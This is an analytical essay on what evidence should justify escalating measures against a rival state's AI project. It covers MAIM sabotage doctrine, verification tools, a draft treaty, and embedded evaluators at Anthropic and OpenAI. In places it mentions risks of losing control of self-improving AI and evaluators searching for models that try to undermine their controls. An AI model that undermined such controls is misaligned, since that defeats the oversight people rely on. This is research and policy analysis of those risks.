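The harm a delay would do is a question of fact, and officials who want to act have a reason to exaggerate it. In 2003 American intelligence agencies thought Iraq was years from a nuclear weapon, while Mohamed ElBaradei was asking for a few more months. Inspectors may also slow the work they are looking for, in which case waiting does little harm. The military timetable did make it harder to wait, but the United States had created that deadline itself by sending the troops.

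### A standard that rises with the measure

Higgins wrote that judges generally agree that "the graver the charge the more confidence must there be" in the evidence. The threshold formula appears to imply the opposite, because a graver danger lowers the probability at which a state should act.

Both ideas make sense once the accusation is separated from the response. An accusation that a state is building a terrible weapon is a good reason to start investigating early, on modest evidence, but not to start bombing on the same evidence. Such accusations tend to bring severe responses, which do great damage if the accusation is wrong. The standard of proof should therefore depend mainly on what the accuser proposes to do, how much harm it would cause if the accusation were false, and whether anyone could undo it.

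Michael Doyle, a political scientist who had advised UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, offered a broader test in *Striking First* (2008). He thought the traditional law was too strict for some modern threats and the Bush doctrine was much too loose. He argued that states should take their case to the Security Council first, and that anyone judging a preventive measure should consider how lethal the threat is, how likely it is, whether the response is legitimate, and whether the target and the response are within the law. For Doyle, legitimacy includes proportion and necessity, so a state that could achieve its aim with a blockade should not invade.

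His fourth consideration separates Iraq from most AI projects. Iraq was under binding orders to disarm and prove that it had, so its failure to explain missing anthrax was itself a violation. No treaty forbids a state from building superintelligence, so an accuser could not point to a broken obligation and would need better evidence of the danger.

Doyle's test does not set a standard of proof for each measure, but one can be chosen from the four levels that Green describes. The table shows one way to match levels to measures.

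| Measure | What a mistake would cost | Evidence it should need |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and a request for access | Some embarrassment and exposed secrets | Specific evidence pointing to a danger |
| Narrow trade restrictions, with stated conditions for lifting them | Lost trade, mostly recoverable | The danger is more likely than not |
| Broad sanctions, or sabotage that destroys equipment | Hardship or lasting damage, and possible retaliation | Clear and convincing evidence |
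| A military strike | Deaths, and possibly a war | Clear and convincing evidence that the danger is real and close, and that nothing milder would stop it in time |

The last row is more demanding than the 20% threshold in the first example. Courts do not attach percentages to their standards, but if clear and convincing means something like 75%, the formula gives that threshold only when the harm from a strike is 375 instead of 100. That figure is plausible once the harm includes the foreigners killed, the risk of a wider war and the chance that other states will be encouraged to do the same. Even then, O'Connell would call the strike unlawful unless an attack was under way or the Security Council had approved it.

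The earlier cases fit this ladder fairly well. The satellite pictures of Kumchang-ri justified a demand to visit. The soil sample from Al-Shifa justified taking a second sample and asking hard questions, but not a cruise missile strike. In Syria the evidence for a reactor was clear and convincing, and the argument was over whether exposing the reactor would have been enough.

Syria also shows the weakness of going step by step. A request for access warns the target, which may then hide the evidence or protect it with air defences. Israel feared a response like this, and a reactor is much more dangerous to bomb once it is operating. A state may sometimes have to skip the lower steps, but it should then have specific evidence that they would fail, because a general suspicion that the other side cheats is too easy to form.

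A measure is reversible only if the state that imposed it is willing to lift it. The sanctions on Iraq stopped meeting that condition once the United States made clear that disarming would not be enough to end them. Trade restrictions therefore belong low on the ladder of coercive measures only when the target knows what would end them.

A state that threatens force should have evidence almost as good as it would need to use force. The UN Charter bans both, and a government that threatens an attack may have to choose between carrying it out and losing its credibility, as Washington did in early 2003. The same standard should apply to a threat to sabotage a rival's AI project, even if whoever makes it hopes never to carry it out.

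## What would count as evidence against an AI project?

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper that sets out a doctrine for sabotaging a rival's bid for superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper calls the doctrine Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that made an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" could expect its rivals to respond with "preventive sabotage".

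The three fear that a state with sole control of superintelligence could build weapons nobody else could resist, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, distinguish this from today's practice of using AI to assist human researchers.

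Under MAIM, states would watch one another's projects, mainly by spying. If a project looked threatening, a rival could secretly degrade its training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the other side a chance to back down. The doctrine also calls for states to discuss their red lines, agree on ways to check each other's projects, and build data centres away from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

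Threatening to stop a rival's research requires better intelligence than nuclear deterrence does. A government will know when someone has attacked it with nuclear weapons, but to stop a rival's research it has to judge, before any harm has occurred, how far the research has got.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line. A rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the line, others must be able to see it do so, and everyone must know where the line is. The other four concern whether the threat is believable and painful enough to change the rival's mind.

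### Four claims in one accusation

A government that accuses another of "building superintelligence" may be making as many as four claims, and each needs its own evidence. The CIA mistook a possible use of Iraq's aluminum tubes for their actual use, and the same error can occur with any of these claims.

| Claim | Evidence that would help to show it | How the tubes error could recur |
|---|---|---|
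| The project has the compute | Chip sales; the size and power supply of its data centres | It could get the chips, so it must have them |
| It is training a frontier model | Records, staff accounts or access showing what the machines are running | The data centre could train one, so it must be doing so |
| The model has a given capability | Tests of the model itself | A model that large could do it, so it must be able to |
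| The model or its intended use is dangerous | Plans and orders; the safeguards around the model | It could help with an attack, so it must be meant for one |

Outsiders have the best chance of checking the claim about compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips in data centres) used to train and run AI models. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that developing the most capable models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the largest AI data centre in operation, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of power for its computers, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor.

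Power is only a rough guide to compute, however. Epoch AI also estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. An analyst who could measure a data centre's power supply but did not know which chips it held could badly misjudge its capabilities.

An analyst who knows how much compute a project has may still not know what the compute is for, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for the public. Jason Ross Arnold gives a hypothetical example in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. The officials activate their sabotage plans, and China may retaliate.

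If China would have bought about as many chips for a cloud service as for a superintelligence project, the purchase should not change the officials' minds about whether it has a superintelligence project. The CIA should have applied the same test to the tubes.

Capabilities are harder to judge from a distance, because even developers cannot reliably predict them. MIRI notes that developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. A model can also improve considerably after its main training, through further training or software that lets it use tools and work in steps. A foreign analyst who learned the exact size of a training run would still know less than the developer about what the model could do.

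Capabilities are also dual-use, since a model that is better at programming in general is probably better at AI research too. *Superintelligence Strategy* names sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research as critical capabilities. A company could develop some of these while trying to build a better product for programmers, so having them is weak evidence of a bid for dominance.

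An AI project can be dangerous because its owners intend to use it against others or because they might lose control of it. Documents, orders or a well-placed informant could provide evidence of intent. But a government with peaceful plans could still be careless, and judging whether its safeguards would hold against a system more capable than any yet built is largely forecasting.

Specialists disagree about those forecasts. Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that superintelligence will come through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single advance will let one country dominate. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that automated research could put one country far ahead soon after it begins. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes three views of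 where AI is heading and discusses why their supporters disagree. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) discusses whether the greatest risks come from the uncertain period before very advanced AI or from the race itself.

Full access to a rival's model would answer some of these questions, such as whether it can already write a working cyberweapon. But it would not settle the argument between Mazarr and Hendrycks, because they disagree about what such a model would lead to. Inspectors who found nerve gas in Iraq would not have had to argue about whether it was a weapon.

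Separating the four claims also shows how quickly doubts add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst is 90% sure a project has the compute. If it does, he sees a 70% chance that it is training a frontier model. If it is, he sees a 60% chance that the model has the feared capability, and if the model has that capability, a 50% chance that it is dangerous. The chance that all four claims are true is then about 19%. A minister who hears only that the analyst is "90% sure" about the project could easily mistake that for the probability of danger.

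The 19% covers only one route to danger, though. A project with less compute than its rivals might catch up through better methods, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did in January 2025 with R1, a model developed with much less money and infrastructure than comparable American models. Arnold quotes a report that senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Evidence of compute, whether weak or strong, is therefore not enough to establish whether a project is dangerous.

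### Can rivals see enough?

Arnold thinks MAIM has four problems with observing rivals. The obvious things to watch are chips, compute and data centres, but progress also comes from new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data, which are much harder to see. Progress may come in bursts, faster than spies can report it. There are many laboratories to monitor at once, some with several sites. Spying can also provoke a conflict, since an agent who learns how far a rival has got may also learn how to catch up.

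Iraqi officials had a similar fear of the UN inspectors in the 1990s. A government that expects any observer to steal its research has a reason to keep observers out, whether or not its project is dangerous.

Arnold thinks both kinds of error could be disastrous. A false positive could start a war over a cloud service, while a false negative could leave one country in control of everyone else. He worries that each side will therefore try to strike first, much as Luban feared would happen if states generally accepted preventive war. Arnold still considers MAIM a useful starting point and wants states to track more indicators and set clear thresholds for action.

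MIRI doubts that a good threshold exists where Hendrycks puts it. It argues that by the time AI systems are doing all the research, a rival may have very little time left to react. A country could also approach the threshold in small steps, none of which would justify an attack, because AI already speeds up AI research and will do so more with each new model.

MIRI also found a circular argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that the threat of sabotage will give states the leverage to demand inspections, but a state needs those inspections to tell when a rival has crossed the line that would trigger sabotage, and its threat isn't credible unless it can tell. The only alternative MIRI could see was to threaten things not clearly connected with dangerous AI, and it expected states to resist such blackmail.

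The defence analyst Iskander Rehman, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, compared detecting superintelligence with detecting the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. British and American weather aircraft carried paper filters that picked up radioactive particles after the explosion, but some senior officials in Washington did not believe that the American monopoly was over until they saw corroborating intelligence. Rehman expects no equivalent of those filters for superintelligence. Neither side is likely to know for certain when the other has reached the threshold, and people may recognise superintelligence only gradually, even after someone has built it.

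He also notes that private companies, rather than governments, lead the work in the United States, and that important military technology could develop without Washington's knowledge. A government might therefore sincerely deny a project that one of its companies was running. Outsiders could at least presume that Iraq's rulers knew what their weapons programs were doing, although several of Saddam's officials turned out to be mistaken.

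### The reply from MAIM's defenders

Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of what Arnold says about poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs, but they attribute these problems to the race to superintelligence, not to MAIM. They think powerful states will try to stop a rival that seems about to dominate them, whatever doctrine those states have announced, so discussing red lines in advance and agreeing on smaller steps before larger ones would make a dangerous situation somewhat safer.

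They also say that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. If it proved faster than that, states could enforce earlier red lines using the checking arrangements that MAIM proposes.

Hendrycks and Khoja do not think the lines have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tried to find out exactly how destructive it would have to be. Laws with vague words such as "reasonable" still restrain people. Where talking has failed to make a line clear, they write, an early act of sabotage can show the rival that it has gone too far.

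The comparison with cyberattacks is less helpful than its proponents think. When the power grid fails, everyone knows that something has happened, even if they argue about who did it and how to respond. But an AI might begin recursively improving itself inside a data centre that looks the same as it did the week before. A vague red line can work if both sides can see the events they might argue about, but with AI they could disagree about both where the line is and what the other side has done. Sabotage meant as a warning would then puzzle a government that did not believe it had crossed the line.

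Their point about time is stronger. If a recursion took a year, spies and inspectors would have many chances to notice it, and a government that was unsure in January could look again in March. But a long recursion helps only if someone notices when it starts. The small steps MIRI describes make the start hard to notice, because people do less and less of the work before research becomes "fully autonomous".

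Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is weakest on what counts as proof of bad intent. They argue that a rival who protects its project against sabotage and dismisses demands for transparency and negotiation would give others "ample confirmation" of its "belligerent intentions". A state that refuses all verification does deserve more suspicion, but a peaceful owner would also protect a data centre after hearing that foreign governments might attack it. Mazarr recommends that the United States protect its own AI facilities this way and considers the policy stabilising. If Beijing applied Hendrycks and Khoja's rule, it could read that policy as part of a bid for dominance.

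American analysts made the same mistake about Iraq's resistance to inspection. MAIM would make this mistake more likely, because the threat gives innocent and guilty projects the same reason to protect themselves.

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM with US efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development. American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites three months earlier had delayed the program but left the attackers knowing less about Iran's uranium. Sabotaging an AI project could also delay it and leave the attackers knowing less about it. MIRI thinks developers could often recover by restoring an earlier saved version of a model.

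Mazarr rejects MAIM altogether. He doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI could be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because he sees no obvious point at which to attack. He and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He proposes instead that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each gather as much intelligence as possible and make its own society harder to damage.

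Mazarr's alternative depends heavily on gradual progress, which would give governments little need to attack in a hurry and, at any single step, no strong evidence that they should. If Hendrycks is right about a sudden leap, a government that had promised restraint might have to watch a rival win, but the evidence for acting would also arrive very late. Mazarr concedes that leaders who believed in a sudden leap might act on that belief even if it were false, but he sees little sign so far that American or Chinese officials think this way.

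A country that accuses a rival may also have motives other than fear of the rival's success. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of advanced AI for themselves, as well as to deny them to others. A country that is slightly behind, or slightly ahead and worried about its lead, could gain from a strike even if the target was harmless, which is a reason to check its accusation against evidence from another source.

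### Is this easier or harder than Iraq?

Some evidence would be easier to gather than it was in Iraq. A data centre that uses as much power as a city stays in one place, unlike Curveball's mobile factories, which could supposedly be anywhere on the country's roads. Chips come from a small number of suppliers, so investigators can start with sales records. Arnold notes that leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models for anyone to use. Foreign experts can test these models, though a company may have a better one it has not released.

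But inspectors in Iraq also had an agreed list of forbidden weapons. Once experts had found that the al-Samoud 2 missile flew farther than allowed, nobody needed to prove what Saddam meant to do with it. No such list exists for AI. Many governments and companies openly own huge data centres, so an accusation based on finding one depends on the harder claims about capability and danger.

MIRI's proposal would partly solve this by setting red lines much earlier in the process, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres, which others could monitor. Such a rule would forbid projects because of what they could do, and many of the projects it stopped would be harmless. MIRI admits that the rule would delay some of AI's benefits. But if states had agreed to it, breaking it would itself be the offence, just as Iraq's secret order for the tubes broke UN rules whatever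 the tubes were for. Without an agreement, a government that attacked a data centre because of its size would repeat the error made over the tubes.

The comparison with 1990 is less comforting, because US agencies missed an Iraqi nuclear program even though it was an industrial one. An important advance in AI might consist of an idea and some code, developed by a small team on machines that everyone already knew about. DeepSeek's R1 is an example of a missed capability. It did no great harm, but a government could miss a dangerous model in the same way.

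Correcting a mistake afterwards could also be harder. In Iraq, the ISG could search the country and settle the main question. If a strike destroyed a data centre and the model in it, investigators might never learn whether the model would have been dangerous. The attacker would say it had prevented a catastrophe, and the target would deny it. People still have this argument about the Al-Shifa factory in Sudan, where the question was simpler because it was only whether someone had made one particular chemical.

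### Accusations behind the trade restrictions

The United States already coerces some AI firms by restricting trade, mainly through the Commerce Department's Entity List. American suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods to any company on the list. On 23 November 2026 the department added Singapore-based Megaspeed and six other firms. According to IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026), officials will normally refuse licences to sell to them.

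The department suspects the firms of helping prohibited users get restricted AI chips. Its published reason, quoted in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), was a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in this. The accusation is about compute, and is cautious because it could be true even if no chip had yet reached a prohibited user.

The firms have denied a stronger claim than the department made. Megaspeed says it obeys the law. Another listed company, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which called the listing "erroneous", according to Liang (2026), in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*. Alibaba denied that any restricted chips had been diverted and said it would take legal action. Its denial and the department's reason could both be true. A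 company can produce records of what it has done with its chips, but it can hardly prove that there is no risk it will do something else with them later.

American officials did investigate Megaspeed before they acted. According to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), they opened an inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and in May 2025 they asked the chipmaker Nvidia for records of its sales to the company. Officials from the United States and Singapore also inspected a site and interviewed Megaspeed's then chief executive. The Commerce and Justice departments disclosed these steps on 17 November, six days before the listing. It is somewhat reassuring that officials looked at records, but outsiders can't judge the accusation without knowing what the records showed.

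Singapore had not reached a conclusion when Washington acted. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 24 November that Singapore was still investigating and had asked the Americans for information. If Singapore confirms the suspicion, the case against Megaspeed will be much stronger, since Singapore has less interest than the United States in keeping chips from China. A mistaken listing would be easier to correct than a mistaken strike, because the department can remove a company from the list.

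Alibaba has had some success against another American listing. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba to a list of companies it says are linked to China's military. The Chinese news site Guancha, in *阿里巴巴回应子公司被列入美实体清单* (2026), reports that Alibaba sued and that a federal judge in California ruled in its favor on related lobbying restrictions. The ruling shows that an accused firm can sometimes get a hearing outside the department that accused it, though it did not decide whether Alibaba has military links.

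The public evidence about DeepSeek is thinner. A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that the company had supported China's military and intelligence operations. This claim is about how DeepSeek's work is used, so nobody could check it by testing the company's published models. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) describes a later Reuters report that a government committee had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List that year. The Trump administration then held back to avoid friction with Beijing.

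Qi (2026) adds in *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* that the committee's members come from the Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and Treasury departments. When Reuters asked about the decision, the Commerce bureau responsible for the list replied only that it regularly uses the list and other tools against bad actors. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) that China's Foreign Ministry accused Washington of overstretching the idea of national security.

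The administration may have been right to put relations with Beijing first. But because it did, a company's absence from the list is weak evidence about whether officials think the company is dangerous. To know how strong the case against DeepSeek is, outsiders would have to see the evidence the committee saw.

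## Who could check an accusation about an AI project?

No international body has the power to inspect an AI project, so no outsider can test an accusation like the American one against DeepSeek. When the United States accused Iraq of enriching uranium, the IAEA could inspect the sites. Researchers have begun to work out what AI inspectors could examine and how much they would learn.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two jobs. Inspectors have to check what a country does with its declared computing sites, and check that it has no undeclared ones. The second job is harder, as it was in Iraq.

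### What each tool can show

The largest AI data centres are hard to hide. An H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, draws 700 watts. A site with hundreds of thousands of them needs as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can detect the transmission lines, the substation and the waste heat. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s or the equivalent. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. Satellite images also cannot show what the computers in a building are doing, and Baker and colleagues treat such images only as a supplement to better methods.

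Sales records can show who bought the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and several smaller sites can increasingly work together as one. But sales records don't show where smuggled chips end up, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

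With permission to enter a data centre, inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to check that they stay there. This needs no new technology. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. The owner could log every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample of them in a data centre both sides trusted, to see whether the results matched. They would then add up the computing in the log and check that the chips had too little time left for a forbidden training run. Power meters, or devices that read the traffic between chips, could help show whether the log was complete.

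Scher and Thiergart also favour the simpler method of limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips. Chips exchange far more data when they train a model than when they answer users' questions, so chips with slow connections could still answer questions but could not train a large model efficiently.

| Tool | Question it answers | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite, heat and power data | Is there a large data centre here? | Yes, for large sites |
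| Chip sales records | Who bought chips, and at least how many? | The records exist, but with gaps |
| Site inspection | How many chips are here, and of what kind? | Yes, with permission |
| Location signals from chips | Have declared chips moved? | Needs chips that resist tampering |
| Monitoring of declared chips | Are they training a new model or running an old one? | Mostly needs years of development |
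| Tests of the model in a sealed environment | What can it do? | Simple versions soon, but the science of testing is immature |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Is someone hiding a site or a project? | Yes, but nobody knows how well they would work |

Most of the proposed tools apply to things that inspectors already know about. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check or support a ban on certain AI research. Seventeen concern organisations or chips that a country has declared, and only eight target covert projects. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest challenge. Researchers can test many new ideas on very few chips, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

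Inspectors would therefore depend on people to reveal what a government was hiding. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best means of finding covert projects. He suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But AI systems are doing a growing share of AI research. Once they can do nearly all of it, a secret project will need chips but few human experts, so fewer people will be able to report it.

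Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checking: security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, power meters and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. They call the layers largely independent and think each could verify compliance alone if fully developed. Only the last three, which rely on people, could be available soon.

Those three tools all depend partly on someone inside the project talking or lying unconvincingly, so loyal or frightened staff could defeat all three at once. Adding one tool that worked differently would help much more than adding several of the same kind.

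### The draft agreement of November 2025

These tools are of little use unless someone has the right to use them. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, drafted a full treaty to show who might have that right. The treaty would halt work towards superintelligence until the world could build it safely. They admit that governments currently lack the political will to sign it.

The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 took, and require approval for runs above 10²². Members would have to keep any chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, at a declared site open to inspection.

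An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and both would have to consent to its decisions. The council would appoint the head of a technical body, which would set detailed rules, receive declarations and coordinate inspections. Before a training run that needed approval could start, both American and Chinese inspectors would have to be at the site and agree in writing.

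National intelligence agencies would do much of the searching for violations, since the technical body would have no spies or satellites of its own. Members would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and similar methods. The United States and China would each run a separate verification effort, and the technical body would have to give both of them everything it learned. Two rival services are less likely to repeat each other's mistakes than the allied services that exchanged reports about Iraq.

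A member that suspected another would notify that member and the council. The accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. If the explanation did not settle the matter, the accuser could request a challenge inspection, but it would need "credible information about dangerous AI activities". Once the council approved, the accused would have 24 hours to open the site to inspectors both sides accepted. This procedure is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to Scher, the Convention's members have never used their right to such an inspection. Because the council works by consensus, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites.

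The draft also allows any member to take "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes, against any state or company in the world. The member would need "credible evidence" that the target was trying, or about to try, to develop superintelligence in breach of the agreement's limits. Except in emergencies, the member should first try measures such as sanctions. It would not need the council's permission, and the council would review the action only afterwards.

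This standard is too weak for military force. The draft does not define "credible", a word American agencies applied to Curveball in 2002. It also uses almost the same phrase for a request to look at a data centre as for a decision to bomb one.

The accuser would not have to prove what the project was for, because members would assume that anyone who broke the training limits without authorisation was aiming at superintelligence. This assumption is fair among states that have accepted the limits, but it is much harder to justify applying it to a state that never signed.

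A member that attacked would have to publish its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping, but not its evidence. The consensus rule would apparently let the United States or China veto a finding that its own strike was unjustified.

Scher and colleagues reply that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty allows, and that clear rules strengthen deterrence and make abuse less likely. The draft does forbid members to use an attack as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a regime. But most of the errors over Iraq were about evidence, and the draft requires very little evidence.

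### One unexplained data centre

Suppose the agreement is in force and a satellite photographs a large new building in a country that has not joined. The building has its own substation and rows of cooling equipment, so analysts know it will use a lot of electricity. It could be a data centre, but aluminium smelters and desalination plants need comparable amounts.

Over the next few weeks, heat readings and the layout of the cooling point to a data centre, and analysts put its power supply at 70 megawatts. At 700 watts a chip, that could run at most 100,000 H100s, and fewer because the cooling also uses power. This limits the site's computing power only if the chips are H100s, since newer ones could do more with the same power. The analysts also do not know whether the building is full.

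A chipmaker's records then show that a local cloud company bought 30,000 H100s. If the chips went to this building, it holds at least that many, since the records may have missed others. The analysts still don't know how the company uses the chips.

The council asks the country for an explanation, but the country is not a member, so the five-day deadline does not bind it. Its government eventually replies that the building houses a national cloud service. The government might say this even if it were false, but analysts can check the claim by looking for customers, and they find several businesses that use the service. The service is therefore real, but the company could also be doing something else in the building.

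Next, a former technician tells a foreign embassy that the company has been training a frontier model. Before relying on him, the analysts have to find out when he worked there and what his job let him see. If a second intelligence service reports the same story, they must also check whether it came from him. Suppose records confirm he worked there until six months ago. The analysts now have specific evidence of training, but it is old and comes from one person.

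The government agrees to a visit, and the inspectors count 50,000 H100s, which establishes how much computing power the site has. The extra 20,000 chips may have been smuggled, but a company might also smuggle chips for an ordinary cloud service.

The inspectors then compare the company's logs for the past month with a sample of jobs that they rerun. They can account for 95% of the chips' time, nearly all of it spent running existing models for customers. The remaining 5% is still enough for a forbidden run. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 50,000 H100s carry out about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a month, and 5% of that is 6.5 × 10²⁴, more than six times the draft's limit. To rule out a forbidden run, the inspectors would have to account for over 99% of the time.

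Idle chips, repairs and careless records could easily explain the missing 5%. The gap alone would also be weak evidence that superintelligence was near, because the limit is deliberately low and 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations is not much more than it took to train R1. The inspectors can honestly report that the site is mainly a cloud service, that they found no forbidden training run, and that they cannot exclude one. Hans Blix had to say much the same about Iraq's missing chemical agent.

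Cameras and monitoring could close the gap for later months, but not for the months before the technician left. If the inspectors found a new model, they could test its capabilities. Governments would still have to argue about whether it was dangerous, and the visit would not show whether the country had another site.

If the government had refused the visit, the analysts would have had only the purchase records, the power estimate and the technician. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal as a sign of cheating or as a violation in itself. The second rule is safer because nobody has to guess why the country refused. Neither rule would bind a country that hasn't joined the agreement.

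### Who would be independent?

The inspectors in this case would work for a body controlled by the United States and China, one of which would probably be the accuser. In a dispute between the two, each could stop the other from dominating the inspection. A third country would not have that protection, so the draft provides no independent verification for it.

The United Nations is the obvious alternative. On 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Such a framework would help check accusations only if states gave its inspectors the right to enter data centres. In Iraq, UN inspectors had the right to enter suspected sites because the Security Council had imposed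 it on a defeated country. The United States and China can each veto a similar resolution about themselves or their friends.

Scher suggests a more modest arrangement in which an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, would approve searches. The accuser would then have to persuade someone else that its evidence was good enough, which the United States did not have to do before it struck the Al-Shifa factory.

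### Evaluators inside the companies

Any such body would need experts, and some of the most practised outside examiners of frontier AI work for small private organisations. One of these is METR, an American nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it was giving a METR team access like an employee's. The team's six members have company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions.

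METR had already spent much of the autumn studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which bears directly on the self-improving AI that MAIM is meant to deter. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team worked for 11 weeks, saw internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, though it did not have unrestricted access. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks, but the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. Since evaluators with the company's cooperation could not narrow that range, a foreign intelligence service would probably do worse.

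METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other AI developers. Readers could not see that evidence, but METR was free to tell them it had been redacted, whereas readers of the 2002 white paper on Iraq could not tell what officials had left out.

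METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that Apollo may publicly describe the limits of its access. A team from Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests,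 according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive, as NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything, but he too thought it fell short of the promise. Anthropic had acknowledged in September, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that nobody had yet set standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

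Inspecting a suspected rival would differ from evaluating Anthropic or OpenAI, which chose their evaluators, agreed on what would be examined, and want the public to believe the results. Their evaluators do not have to check whether the company has an undisclosed second data centre. A suspected government may be hiding something, or may think that the inspectors work for its enemies. Beijing would probably not accept an American nonprofit's word that an American laboratory was harmless, nor would Washington accept a Chinese nonprofit's word about a Chinese laboratory.

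Inspectors would also learn less from a brief visit than from a long stay. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss dangers that arise while the company is still developing it or using it internally. Inspectors who had 24 hours' notice and a few days at the site would mostly see the finished model.

The evaluators' methods could still be useful in disputes between states. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer make specific safety claims, and that evaluators try to confirm or disprove each one and publish the result. Governments could handle an accusation the same way, with separate findings on the chips, the training, the model's abilities and the danger.

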